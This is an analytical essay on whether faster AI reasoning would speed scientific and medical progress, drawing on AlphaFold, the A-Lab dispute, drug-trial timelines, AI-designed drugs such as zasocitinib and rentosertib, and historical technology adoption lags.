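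If Anyone Builds It uses Einstein as evidence for the power of thought. It says that his theory waited eight years for a test on new data, until astronomers measured the bending of starlight during the 1919 eclipse, and that the wait held up no real progress because Mercury's orbit had already shown the theory to be right. But Einstein only finished the theory in 1915, so the wait was less than four years. The prediction he published in 1911, eight years before the eclipse, was only about half the correct value. He corrected it by reasoning before eclipse measurements could reveal the error, but anyone who had relied on the 1911 prediction without testing it would have had the wrong number.

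Other predictions took much longer to confirm. Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916, and detectors first picked them up in September 2015. Peter Higgs and others proposed the mechanism behind the Higgs boson in 1964, and physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, announced the boson's discovery in July 2012. Both tests needed enormous machines, which took decades to develop and build.

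Faster reasoning would have shortened some of the delay between predicting gravitational waves and detecting them. Physicists argued until the late 1950s about whether the waves were real, and Einstein came to doubt them in 1936. Physicists also spent years working out how to measure a change in length far smaller than an atomic nucleus. Particle physicists were able to use Higgs's idea for decades before the particle was detected, but they could not deduce its mass, which the theory left open. Experiments might be dispensable when they only confirm what everyone expects, but an experiment done to confirm a prediction often also provides new information.

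### What AlphaFold needed

Protein structure is the best example so far of a machine finding facts that used to require experiments. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and working out one shape in the laboratory could take a doctorate. AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind presented in 2020, predicts most shapes from the amino acid sequence alone. Its public database holds predictions for more than 200 million proteins, King reports. Many biologists now look up a structure instead of spending years measuring it.

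AlphaFold learned to predict protein structures from about 170,000 that laboratories had worked out and deposited in the Protein Data Bank, an archive that dates from 1971. Duraisamy quotes the claim of Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that AlphaFold did a billion years of doctoral work in one year, and replies that the data had probably taken 100,000 such years to produce. Both figures are rough. Counting structures is simpler. AlphaFold has predicted about 1,200 for each one measured, but it needed the measured ones to learn from. Few other fields have so many results on the same question in one format.

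AlphaFold is also a test of Yudkowsky's argument. In 2013, he wrote that if protein structure prediction turned out to be a purely cognitive problem, molecular nanotechnology was "liable to follow very soon thereafter". Protein structure prediction was also a step in his sketch of a very fast takeoff, which closely resembles the scenario Kelly criticised. Six years after AlphaFold 2, nobody has built the molecular factories he had in mind. He could fairly answer that AlphaFold is a narrow tool, not a superintelligence, and that it solved the problem with laboratory data rather than by thought alone. Still, predicting a protein's static shape turned out to be a smaller part of designing molecular machines than his argument suggested.

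### Predicted crystals and the A-Lab

In materials science, AI can predict far more than laboratories have tested. In November 2023, Google DeepMind announced that its system GNoME had predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures, of which about 380,000 should be stable. Laboratories elsewhere had independently made 736 of those 380,000, about 0.2 per cent. Their results support the predictions, but they did not need GNoME to make the crystals.

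The same month, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) described the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley that tries to make predicted materials. Software proposes a recipe based on the published literature. Robot arms mix the powders, heat them in a furnace and X-ray the product, and other software works out what it contains from the X-ray pattern. If less than half of the product is the intended material, the system tries another recipe. The original paper claimed that the A-Lab made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted in 17 days, running about 21 experiments a day.

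The chemists Robert Palgrave of University College London and Leslie Schoop of Princeton soon disputed this, concluding that the A-Lab had probably discovered no new materials, as Chemistry World (2024) reported. In many real crystals, different elements share the same positions at random. The team's calculations assumed perfect order, so according to Palgrave, two-thirds of the predicted compounds were ordered versions of known disordered ones. He also called the automated reading of the X-ray patterns "completely novice human level". Gerbrand Ceder, a leader of the project, replied that a person could do a better analysis, but that the aim had been to show what a laboratory could do on its own.

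In an *Author Correction* (2026), the team wrote that they had meant materials new to the platform, "not necessarily new to science". After checking the X-ray patterns by hand, they confirmed 36 successes, classed four as inconclusive and removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake. The total is now 36 out of 57, which is respectable for a robot making powders but weak evidence of faster discovery.

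Of the 17 targets that the A-Lab could not make, 11 involved reactions that were too slow, and the laboratory held its samples at temperature for only four hours. When the researchers ground up some of the failed samples by hand and heated them more strongly, two more targets formed. Three other targets failed because their calculated stability was wrong. Szymanski and colleagues found no clear link, over the range they tested, between a compound's calculated stability and whether they managed to make it.

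Reasoning let the A-Lab skip some experiments. It kept a record of which pairs of ingredients reacted and used it to predict the outcome of some recipes, which cut the number of possible recipes by up to 80 per cent. Even so, only 30 per cent of the 353 recipes it tried produced the target. At the A-Lab's pace, one such laboratory would take about 310 years to attempt all of GNoME's stable crystals. With enough money, 310 laboratories could do it in a year, but someone would still have to find out which crystals are useful.

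### What automated laboratories achieve now

The A-Lab is a self-driving laboratory, in which software chooses each experiment based on earlier results and robots carry it out. King traces the idea to two of his own machines, Adam and Eve. Adam chose experiments to distinguish between rival hypotheses about yeast genes, and Eve searched for promising drugs.

Recent systems are fast. *The convergent laboratory* (2026) describes a group that took two hours to test 30 catalysts for turning carbon dioxide into other chemicals, using metal powders that robots had made. It also mentions a shared facility at Carnegie Mellon University, with more than 80 major instruments in 60,000 square feet of laboratory space, that researchers can use instead of each building their own. These figures measure capacity, but not how many of the results held up elsewhere or led to a useful product.

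A better measure is how many experiments the software saves. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 63 comparisons from 42 studies. It used the acceleration factor, the number of experiments a reference method needs to reach a given result divided by the number the software needs. The median was 6, and the factor tended to be higher when there were more variables to adjust.

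The usual baseline was to choose experiments at random. In the review's formula, the median best score after n random experiments is the y for which F(y)^n = ½, where F(y) is the share of all possible materials that score no better than y. A laboratory therefore needs n = ln(½)/ln(0.99), or about 69 random experiments, to have an even chance of finding a material in the top 1 per cent. An acceleration factor of 6 would reduce that to about 12.

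In one comparison, software found the best catalysts among 2,121 compositions with up to 20 times fewer experiments than random choice. The saving compared with a good chemist is probably smaller, because chemists do not choose their experiments at random. Like most of the comparisons, this one was also retrospective. It shows that the software can search well, but the software was searching a table of experiments that people had already done.

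Running fewer experiments can still save a lot of calendar time if they would have happened one after another. Suppose that, in the earlier project with 12 months each of thinking, bench work and waiting, thinking becomes instant and better choices cut the number of experiments to a sixth. This ignores the money that instant thinking would free. If the waiting consists of six two-month experiments in a row, one may now be enough. The project then takes two months of bench work and two of waiting, which is nine times as fast. If the waiting is for a single twelve-month experiment, the project still takes 14 months, which is only 2.6 times as fast.

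According to *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (2026), most of the time in research where each experiment is slow and valuable now goes to the physical experiments, and no longer to the AI's own work. The paper proposes using software to predict the result of a measurement, and making the real measurement only when the prediction is too uncertain. Software can already estimate what a sample contains from its X-ray pattern about a hundred times faster than the standard method. The dispute over the A-Lab is a reason for caution, because a fast laboratory that misreads its results will quickly fill its records with mistakes, and later experiments will build on them.

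In *AI teaches a bitter biology lesson*, the journalist Reed Albergotti (2026) predicts that biology will advance through industrial-scale trial and error, with robots that handle mice and slice tissue in laboratories that never close. His forecast relies on running far more experiments, not on replacing them with reasoning. This approach could work well for questions that a laboratory can split into thousands of short tests, but it would do less for ageing, where much of the delay comes from steps that must happen one after another.

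## How much sooner would new medicines reach patients?

Medicine is a good test of these arguments because researchers can work out how long each stage of drug development takes and how many drugs get through it, using companies' trial registrations and regulators' published decisions.

A new drug usually begins with a target, such as a protein that helps cause a disease. Chemists look for a molecule that acts on the target, improve it, and test it in cells and animals. Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly estimated in 2010 that this work takes about five and a half years. Human trials follow in three phases. In phase 1, doctors give the drug to a few dozen people, usually healthy volunteers, to find a safe dose. In phase 2, they try it on perhaps a hundred or more patients to see whether it seems to work. In phase 3, they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment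 in hundreds or thousands of patients. If the results are good, the company asks a regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), to approve it.

BIO, the American biotechnology trade association, published averages for these stages in 2021, using data from 2011 to 2020:

| Stage | Average length | Share of drugs that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 2.3 years | 52% |
| Phase 2 | 3.6 years | 29% |
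| Phase 3 | 3.3 years | 58% |
| Regulator's review | 1.3 years | 91% |

The four stages take 10.5 years in total, and only about 8 of every 100 drugs that enter phase 1 reach patients. Phase 2 has the lowest pass rate, and drugs often fail there because they don't work. *Must AI cure cancer?*, an essay on the economics of drug research, puts the typical cost of a new drug at more than $2 billion. Spending on drugs that fail accounts for a large part of that cost.

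### What faster discovery would save

Suppose discovery, including laboratory and animal tests, takes six years. With 10.5 years of trials and review, a drug takes 16.5 years from the start of research to approval, slightly more than the usual estimate of 10 to 15. If AI cuts the six years to two and the trials stay as they are, the drug arrives after 12.5 years, which is four years sooner, or 1.3 times as fast. Even instant discovery would leave the 10.5 years of trials and review, so by Amdahl's law the process could be at most 1.6 times as fast.

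AI might instead improve the chance that a drug works. In a 2024 paper on the first AI-discovered drugs to finish trials, Jayatunga and colleagues found that 21 of 24 had passed phase 1 and 4 of 10 had passed phase 2. If those rates held, and drugs passed phase 3 and regulatory review at today's rates, about 18 of every 100 drugs that entered trials would be approved. But with only ten drugs, the true pass rate in phase 2 could be anywhere from about 12 to 74 per cent, so AI may not have improved it.

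The table compares these changes with shorter trials.

| Change | Years from start to approval | Approvals per 100 drugs entering trials |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5 | 8 |
| Discovery takes two years instead of six | 12.5 | 8 |
| More drugs pass phases 1 and 2 | 16.5 | 18 |
| The three trial phases take half as long | 11.9 | 8 |
| Trials and review together take one year | 7 | 8 |
| Discovery takes two years, trials and review one | 3 | 8 |

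How soon a working drug reaches patients depends most on the length of the trials. Cutting trials and review to a year would save 9.5 years, more than twice as much as the faster discovery would. A higher success rate would not get such a drug to patients any sooner, but it would more than double the number of new medicines from the same number of trials.

The answer changes for a disease for which several drugs have already failed. Suppose three drugs fail in phase 2, one after another, before a fourth succeeds. Each failure takes about 12 years, including discovery, so patients wait 52 years. Faster discovery would reduce the wait to 36 years, and halving the length of trials would reduce it to 39. An AI that picked the right drug first would reduce it to 16.5. Companies usually pursue several ideas at once, so real waits are shorter. But when nobody understands a disease well, later attempts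 depend on the results of earlier trials, so avoiding a failure can save more time than speeding up any single stage.

Faster discovery would raise the number of new medicines each year only if more drugs went into trials, which would require more patients, clinics and reviewers. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei said he worried that AI would find drugs so quickly that the approval process would get "jammed up".

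### The long fall in drug-research productivity

The early steps of drug research have already become much faster, but each dollar of research spending has produced fewer new drugs. In 2012, Jack Scannell and colleagues reported that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. They called this Eroom's law, reversing the name in Moore's law, which describes the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Over the same decades, chemists learned to make hundreds of times as many molecules in a year, and DNA sequencing became more than a billion times faster.

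This supports the bottleneck argument, but less strongly than it might seem. Faster screening gave companies more candidates without making each one much more likely to work, whereas a self-improving AI might also choose better ones. Drug development also became harder because regulators asked for more evidence and new drugs had to improve on older ones that were often good and cheap. The decline also seems to have stopped. Scannell and others reported in 2020 that the number of new drugs per dollar had been rising since about 2010.

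If AI helped 18 drugs in 100 succeed instead of 8, and each still cost as much to test, that would make up for about 11 years of decline at the old rate. According to *Must AI cure cancer?*, the investment bank Goldman Sachs estimates that AI could cut development costs by 25 to 30 per cent, which would make up for about four years.

### Amodei's compressed century

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei predicts that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years, which he calls the "compressed 21st century". The AI he has in mind would do nearly everything biologists do, including inventing new methods and telling people or robots which experiments to run.

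His argument starts with research tools. He guesses that biologists discover about one major tool a year, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, and that these discoveries account for more than half of all progress in the field. He thinks that a much larger number of talented researchers could make them at least ten times as often. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many began as small, cheap projects, and most do not depend on one another, so researchers could work on many at once. Some also came much later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

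CRISPR is a good example of a discovery that people might have made sooner by thinking harder, although they spent part of those 25 years on experiments to find out what it does in bacteria. The point about repeated success is weaker, because scientists who have made one great discovery also get better laboratories and more money, which makes a second more likely.

Amodei is very sceptical that AI could produce a century of progress in one year, because of serial delays. He still makes ambitious forecasts, including a doubling of the human lifespan to about 150 years and a fall of 95 per cent or more in both cancer cases and cancer deaths. He supports the cancer forecast by pointing out that death rates have been falling by about 2 per cent a year. At that pace they would fall by 87 per cent in a century, and a 95 per cent fall would take nearly 150 years, so even a century of ordinary progress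 squeezed into a decade would fall slightly short of his forecast.

The timetable also depends on fast trials. Amodei allows for "a few tries" at each problem and about a year for each drug from start to finish, so ten years would leave room for several rounds. If trials and review took as long as they do now, a drug that entered phase 1 on the first day would still be waiting for approval when the ten years ended.

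### Would better drugs make trials faster?

According to Amodei, trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug lengthens survival by a few months and has significant side effects, so it takes a huge trial to show whether it does more good than harm. A drug with a large effect would need a much smaller trial.

Ruxandra Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026), replies that this confuses the chance that a drug works with the time it takes to find out. Teslo has a doctorate in genomics and co-founded a project that campaigns for more and faster trials. She argues that AI could raise the chance of success, but companies would still have to recruit patients, satisfy regulators and wait for the drug to act. She was responding to the February 2026 interview, in which she quotes Amodei as saying that trials might take a year. In the transcript,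 Patel suggests the one-year figure, and Amodei says only that trials will be much faster than now, "but not infinitely fast". Her criticism still applies to him, since the figure appears in his 2024 essay.

Her best evidence comes from osteoporosis, a disease that weakens the bones, mostly in women after the menopause. Researchers can imitate it unusually well in rats by removing the ovaries. Results in these rats predict human responses so accurately that almost 84 per cent of osteoporosis drugs pass phase 3, compared with 58 per cent of all drugs. But better prediction has not been enough to make companies eager to develop these drugs, and only two are in late-stage trials. To win approval, a company must show that its drug prevents fractures, which are rare and unpredictable even in people at high risk. Phase 3 trials therefore follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and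 cost between $500 million and $1 billion.

Teslo also points out that AI needs data from people to design better drugs. Most systems now learn from cells and animals, which are often a poor guide to human patients. Better predictions would therefore depend on results from early human trials, which can't be collected faster than the trials run. It may take many slow trials before AI can make trials a formality.

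A trial's chance of success and its length both depend partly on how large the drug's effect is. A drug with twice the effect generally needs about a quarter as many patients to show that it works. A trial that needs 1,200 patients, recruits 60 a month and follows each for a year takes 32 months. If the drug were twice as effective, the trial would need only about 300 patients and would take 17 months. However well the drug worked, the trial would take at least 12 months as long as it had to follow each patient for a year. Teslo acknowledges that trials can sometimes stop early when the benefit is overwhelming, but she does not think this solves the general problem.

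The COVID-19 vaccines are Amodei's main example of speed. He says that regulators approved them in nine months and arguably should have done so in about two. Moderna settled on its vaccine's design on 13 January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. The first volunteer received the vaccine in March, and the FDA authorised it for emergency use in December. Although the design relied on years of earlier research, producing it instantly would have saved only two days.

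The vaccine worked extremely well, but that only partly explains the speed. The virus was so common that a trial with about 30,000 people produced 196 cases within a few months. Governments also paid for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, and regulators reviewed results as they came in. Two months would still have been difficult, because participants received their second dose four weeks after the first, and the main analysis counted only infections that began at least two weeks after that. A faster answer would have required deliberately infecting volunteers or accepting antibody levels as proof that the vaccine worked.

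Antibody levels are a surrogate endpoint, an early biological sign that stands in for the outcome patients care about. Surrogates are probably the best way to shorten trials of slow diseases. They also attract investment. Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research by the economists Eric Budish, Benjamin Roin and Heidi Williams. Regulators accepted surrogates in about 92 per cent of approvals for blood cancers and about half of those for solid tumours, and blood cancers attracted 112 per cent more private research spending. The study estimated that bringing drugs to market a year sooner would raise research spending by 7 to 23 per cent.

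A surrogate can mislead, however. In a trial of fluoride for osteoporosis published in 1990, the treatment raised bone density in the spine by about a third but did not reduce spinal fractures, and other fractures became more common. To trust a surrogate, researchers need trials that measured both the early sign and the final outcome. Many such trials already existed for bone density, yet getting it qualified as an endpoint took 12 years. Teslo blames the delay on data scattered among companies, a lack of funding and a slow, opaque process at the regulator, not on a lack of scientific ability. AI could analyse the data quickly once companies shared them.

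Ageing is harder, because no completed trial has shown that a treatment makes people live much longer, so researchers cannot look back to see which early signs predicted a longer life. Amodei accepts that reliable markers of ageing may be the most important thing still missing, and says a treatment must not be able to improve them without slowing or reversing ageing itself. Until researchers validate such a marker, even a perfect drug might need decades of trials to prove that it lengthens life.

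Regulators could also save time at the start of trials. In Australia, most early trials can begin once an ethics committee approves them and the company notifies the regulator. In the United States, companies usually must also apply to the FDA. Teslo reports that Australian sites can start giving patients a drug about twice as fast, though her source is informal interviews with industry leaders. Faster starts would bring in early trial data sooner, but they would not shorten a trial that has to wait three years for fractures.

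A year from start to finish seems possible for some vaccines, and perhaps for treatments whose benefits appear within weeks. It is much less likely for treatments for osteoporosis or ageing unless regulators accept good surrogate endpoints. Faster discovery might therefore shift research towards diseases with quick trials, as Teslo expects, and leave people with slow diseases further behind.

### How AI-designed drugs have done so far

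*Must AI cure cancer?* cites a Goldman Sachs analysis of roughly 100 drug candidates developed with AI. The bank put their overall success rate at about 10 per cent, compared with a historical 6 per cent, and expects AI to shorten development by about three years. Half of the time saved would come from the discovery stage.

Goldman does business with investors who may buy shares in these companies, so it has an interest in the answer. The 10 per cent must be largely a projection from earlier stages, because very few of the drugs have completed phase 3. The list also includes old drugs that AI had matched to a new disease. Doctors often already know that such drugs are safe, which makes phase 1 easier to pass whether or not AI chose them.

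Some AI-discovered drugs have failed in phase 2 trials. In 2023, an eczema treatment from the British company BenevolentAI did not reduce itching or inflammation. In 2025, the American company Recursion abandoned a drug for malformed blood vessels in the brain after longer follow-up did not confirm early signs of benefit.

Zasocitinib, a daily pill for psoriasis, has come closest to approval. Its designers relied heavily on physics-based simulations of how molecules bind to their targets, along with some machine learning, so it is debatable whether the drug counts as AI-designed. Takeda, which owns it, funded two phase 3 trials with 693 and 1,108 patients. HealthDay's *AAD* (2026), a report from a dermatology conference, says that after 16 weeks about 70 per cent of patients on zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin, compared with about 12 per cent on a placebo and 31 per cent on apremilast,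 an older pill.

A later trial compared zasocitinib with deucravacitinib, an approved drug that acts on the same target. According to HealthDay's *EADV* (2026), psoriasis had cleared completely after 16 weeks in 36.5 per cent of the 301 patients on zasocitinib and 13.9 per cent of the 303 on deucravacitinib. HCPLive's *Are Oral Treatments Changing Psoriasis Care?* (2026) reports that the FDA has accepted Takeda's application for priority review, in which the agency normally aims to decide four months sooner than in a standard review. No regulator appears to have approved zasocitinib yet.

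These results also show the limits of Amodei's argument about large effects. With a difference of 70 per cent against 12, about a dozen patients in each group would usually be enough to show that zasocitinib beats a placebo. But Takeda's first two trials had 1,801 patients and lasted 52 and 60 weeks. Large, long trials also show whether the benefit lasts, how the drug compares with other treatments, and whether it has rarer side effects. However well a drug works, a company has to give it to about 3,000 people to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one case of a side effect that affects one in a thousand. Regulators could accept less safety data before approval and watch patients more closely afterwards, but then more people would take the drug before anyone knew its rarer risks.

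Rentosertib is a clearer case of AI design. Its maker, Insilico Medicine, used AI to choose the target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule. The drug is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs. In a phase 2a trial of 71 patients in China, published in Nature Medicine in 2025, those on the highest daily dose could breathe out 98.4 millilitres more air after 12 weeks than at the start. Patients on a placebo lost 20.3 millilitres, as Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* also reports.

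That would be a valuable effect in a disease that existing drugs only slow down. But only 18 patients took that dose and 17 took the placebo. Given the published margins of error, the true difference could be anywhere from about −10 to 250 millilitres, so the improvement might be due to chance. Insilico also says the drug lowered patients' "biological age" on six measures, but nobody has shown that lowering these measures makes people live longer.

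The phase 3 trial should settle whether the drug helps the lungs. Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026) gives a planned enrolment of 320 patients, who will take the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks. The treatment alone will therefore take the whole year that Amodei allows for a drug. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that the first patient had received a dose, and the trial's lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years from the start of phase 3 "under favorable conditions". Insilico says it went from choosing the target to a molecule ready for final animal tests in about 18 months, far faster than usual. But the first volunteer took the drug in late 2021, and even if everything goes well, it will probably reach patients eight or nine years after that, in 2029 or 2030. The industry average is 10.5 years.

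## What delays a discovery after it has been made?

After a drug is approved, doctors still have to hear about it, insurers have to pay for it and patients have to take it. Most inventions never go through a clinical trial, but they too can go unused for decades after people know they work.

The shipping container needed almost no new science. In 1956 the American trucking businessman Malcom McLean sent a converted tanker from Newark to Houston with 58 metal boxes on its deck. According to Marc Levinson's history *The Box* (2006), loading loose cargo by hand then cost $5.83 a ton, while McLean's staff estimated that loading the boxes cost about 16 cents a ton. Even so, containers did not take over the main ocean routes until the 1970s. Ports had little reason to invest in cranes, or shipowners in container ships, until the other side had invested. Each company used its own size of box until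 international committees agreed on standard ones. Dockworkers fought a change that would eliminate many of their jobs, and on the American west coast employers had to offer job guarantees and early pensions to get their agreement.

Other technologies have met similar obstacles. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) points out that cars needed roads, petrol stations and repair shops as well as car factories. People often have to learn new skills, and firms may have to reorganise their work or find a new way of making money. Knowledge also has to reach the people who could use it. *A Second Industrial Enlightenment*, an essay that draws on the economic historian Joel Mokyr, argues that faster discovery will keep leading to further discoveries only if researchers and practitioners share what they learn, including their failures.

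Builders have known how to put up tall blocks with steel frames and lifts since the 1880s, yet many rich cities are still short of homes. Land and borrowing are expensive, but the law is a large part of the problem. In 2019 the New York Times found that many American cities allowed only detached single-family houses on about 75 per cent of their residential land. Homeowners have reasons to keep such rules, since new building brings noise and may hold down the value of their homes. Many of the people who would move in cannot vote there because they live elsewhere. If an AI designed a block of flats that cost half as much to build, it still could not be built on a plot where the law allows only one house.

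In 2016, Auckland allowed denser building on about three-quarters of its residential land. The economists Ryan Greenaway-McGrevy and Peter Phillips (2023) compared areas with and without the new rules, and estimated that the reform led to permits for almost 22,000 extra homes in five years, about 4 per cent of the city's housing stock. Critics dispute how many of these homes builders would have put up anyway, but the homes required no new inventions.

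### How factories took up electricity

The best-known study of slow adoption, by the economic historian Paul David (1990), concerns electric motors in American factories. Thomas Edison opened his first generating stations in the early 1880s, but David found that around 1900 electric motors still supplied only about 5 per cent of factories' mechanical power, and that they took roughly two more decades to reach half. By 1929 the share was nearly 80 per cent, according to *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999). David compared electric motors with computers, which had also spread widely without much visible effect on productivity.

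In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long shafts under the ceiling, and belts carried the power down to the machines. Many owners who bought electric motors kept most of this arrangement and used each motor to drive a group of machines. The large gains came when they gave every machine its own motor. Without heavy shafts overhead, a factory could be a light, single-storey building with its machines arranged in the order of the work, and one department could stop without stopping the others. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, concluded that the energy saved mattered less than the extra output from the same equipment and workers.

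Owners had good reason to wait while their old factories still worked. If an old factory costs $100,000 a year to run, and a new electric one would cost $70,000 plus $40,000 a year to pay off the building, the owner does better to keep the old one, because the money spent on it is gone either way. If cheaper electricity then cuts the new factory's running costs to $55,000, its total yearly cost falls from $110,000 to $95,000, and rebuilding saves money.

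Electricity became much cheaper after about 1914, as large regional power companies replaced small generators. David and Wright attribute this partly to politics, since the companies largely escaped regulation by town governments and found it easier to raise capital. Relative to other prices, industrial wages were 50 to 70 per cent higher after 1920 than a decade earlier because mass immigration from Europe had ended, which gave employers another reason to reorganise their factories.

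Total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 per cent a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups. David and Wright attribute the surge to the combination of electricity and changes in the labour market. Even so, someone who had judged electricity by its first thirty years would have badly underestimated its effect.

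The factory arithmetic also suggests that a big enough improvement can overcome the delay. If the new factory had cost only $30,000 a year to run, the owner should have pulled down the old one at once. So the history of electricity is a better guide to modest improvements than to tenfold ones.

### The productivity J-curve

Statistics can make the early years of a technology look worse than they are. Firms that adopt a technology such as computing have to spend a lot on training, new procedures and reorganisation, but national accounts mostly leave out the value of what this spending creates (Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, *The Productivity J-Curve*, 2021).

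If a firm whose 100 workers make 100 units a year takes ten of them off production for a year to redesign the work around new software, output falls to 90. The accounts show a 10 per cent fall in productivity, although those ten people have made something valuable. When they return, the new system raises output to 120. The accounts now show a rise of a third in one year, which overstates the gain because they leave out the effort that went into the system. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly like the letter J.

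The three economists estimated the hidden investment from stock-market values. If investors pay more for a company with more computers, and the difference exceeds the value of the computers, the excess may reflect better procedures and trained staff. They calculated that American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 per cent higher than the official figures implied. The estimate is uncertain because the excess could also reflect monopoly power or over-optimistic investors.

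Weak productivity figures are therefore poor evidence that a new technology does little. They are not evidence of a coming boom either, because productivity would also dip if firms spent heavily on a useless technology.

### Two centuries of adoption lags

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimated when 15 technologies reached each of 166 countries over the past two centuries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after it was invented.

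Records often begin long after a technology arrives, so the two economists worked out the arrival date from how its use grew. Growth is usually fast at first and then slows. In their model, the logarithm of use includes a term proportional to ln(t − A), where t is the present date and A the date of arrival. This term contributes a growth rate proportional to 1/(t − A), which halves whenever the time since arrival doubles. If that rate was 10 per cent a year in 1950 and 5 per cent in 1960, the technology arrived in 1940.

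This is a narrower measure than the usual idea of an adoption lag, because it stops when a technology arrives in a country. Widespread use takes longer. Fink and colleagues applied the method to 31 technologies and 139 countries and found an average of 41 years, with large differences between technologies:

| Technology | Year of invention | Average years until it reached a country |
|---|---|---|
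| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar cells | 1954 | 56 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

The lag shortened by about 1.1 per cent for each year later that a technology was invented, or by two-thirds over a century. Comin and Hobijn also found that newer technologies spread faster, so the trend is probably real. But the most recent figures exaggerate it, because the data end in 2023 and a technology invented in 2009 could not have shown a lag of more than 14 years. For mobile networks, Fink and colleagues also counted everyone within range of a signal, whether or not they had a phone. They kept only the 57 per cent of their estimates that were plausible and precise.

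Solar power shows that institutions are not always to blame for slow adoption. Bell Labs made the first practical silicon cell in 1954, but solar panels were far too expensive for ordinary use. Their price has fallen by more than 99 per cent since the mid-1970s. Much of the 56-year lag was therefore time that engineers and manufacturers spent making panels better and cheaper. Better theory might have shortened some of that time, though manufacturers learned much of what they needed to know by making panels.

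A new technology may also reach a country without changing many lives there. Comin and Mestieri (2013) found in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?* that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they got new technologies, but falling further behind in how much they used them. In the data of Fink and colleagues, developing economies use a typical technology about 53 per cent as intensively as advanced economies do. Mobile networks are an exception, perhaps because poorer countries could build them without first laying telephone lines to every house.

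### "AI as Normal Technology"

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this history to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They expect AI to transform the economy, as electricity did, but over decades. They separate the invention of AI methods from the building of useful products (innovation) and the spread of those products (diffusion). In an example from Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, one company trains a new language model, another uses it to build a legal research tool, and law firms then have to start using the tool.

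Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument holds even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast, because they think most benefits and risks come from using AI rather than developing it. That makes their essay one of the clearest defences of the claim that a self-improving AI would change little for some time. But they reject a fast takeoff and consider superintelligence, as people usually describe it, incoherent. Their forecast covers a world where AI is far better than in 2025 but remains under human control.

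"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that adoption will be slowest where mistakes could do serious harm. Epic, an American maker of hospital software, sold a tool meant to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. The software took into account whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it partly relied on doctors having already spotted the infection. Such errors are hard to find in complex models, which is one reason for hospitals and regulators to be careful.

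Learning on the job is slow when mistakes are dangerous. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, needed only a few hours of playing against itself to become better at chess than any person. Self-driving cars also improve with practice, but their makers needed more than two decades because they could not put unsafe cars on public roads just to collect data. Even where safety matters less, much of what an organisation knows exists only in its employees' heads, so AI developers may have to learn how to make their systems useful in one industry, or one company, at a time.

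Their evidence from prediction software is also weaker than it looks. They reviewed about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, and found that most still rely on decades-old statistics. They attribute this largely to caution about safety. But newer methods may not be much better at such predictions, in which case a court that keeps an old formula is not necessarily slow to adopt a better one. In a 2020 study that Narayanan co-wrote, 160 teams tried to predict how children's lives would turn out, and the best complex models did only slightly better than a simple formula with four variables.

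*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, objects that AI's effects may be gradual at first and then speed up. This is a fair criticism of any forecast based on past technologies. Factory owners had to redesign their factories around the electric motor, but a sufficiently capable AI might do much of the redesigning itself.

### How far AI had spread by 2026

Individuals took up chatbots quickly. OpenAI said in October 2025 that 800 million people were using ChatGPT every week. In August 2024, less than two years after its launch, about 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, whereas personal computers had reached only 20 per cent after three years. But a personal computer cost thousands of dollars, and anyone with a phone can try a chatbot for free.

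Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to measure adoption by hours of use. In the same 2024 survey, people used generative AI in only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. In *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*, the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming (2025) put the share at 5.7 per cent for August 2025. That is still low, but electric motors took almost two decades to supply 5 per cent of factory power. By this comparison, AI is spreading about six times as fast. However, a share of working hours is only loosely comparable to a share of factory power, and when motors supplied 5 per cent of that power, most factories had not yet begun the reorganisation that made motors so valuable.

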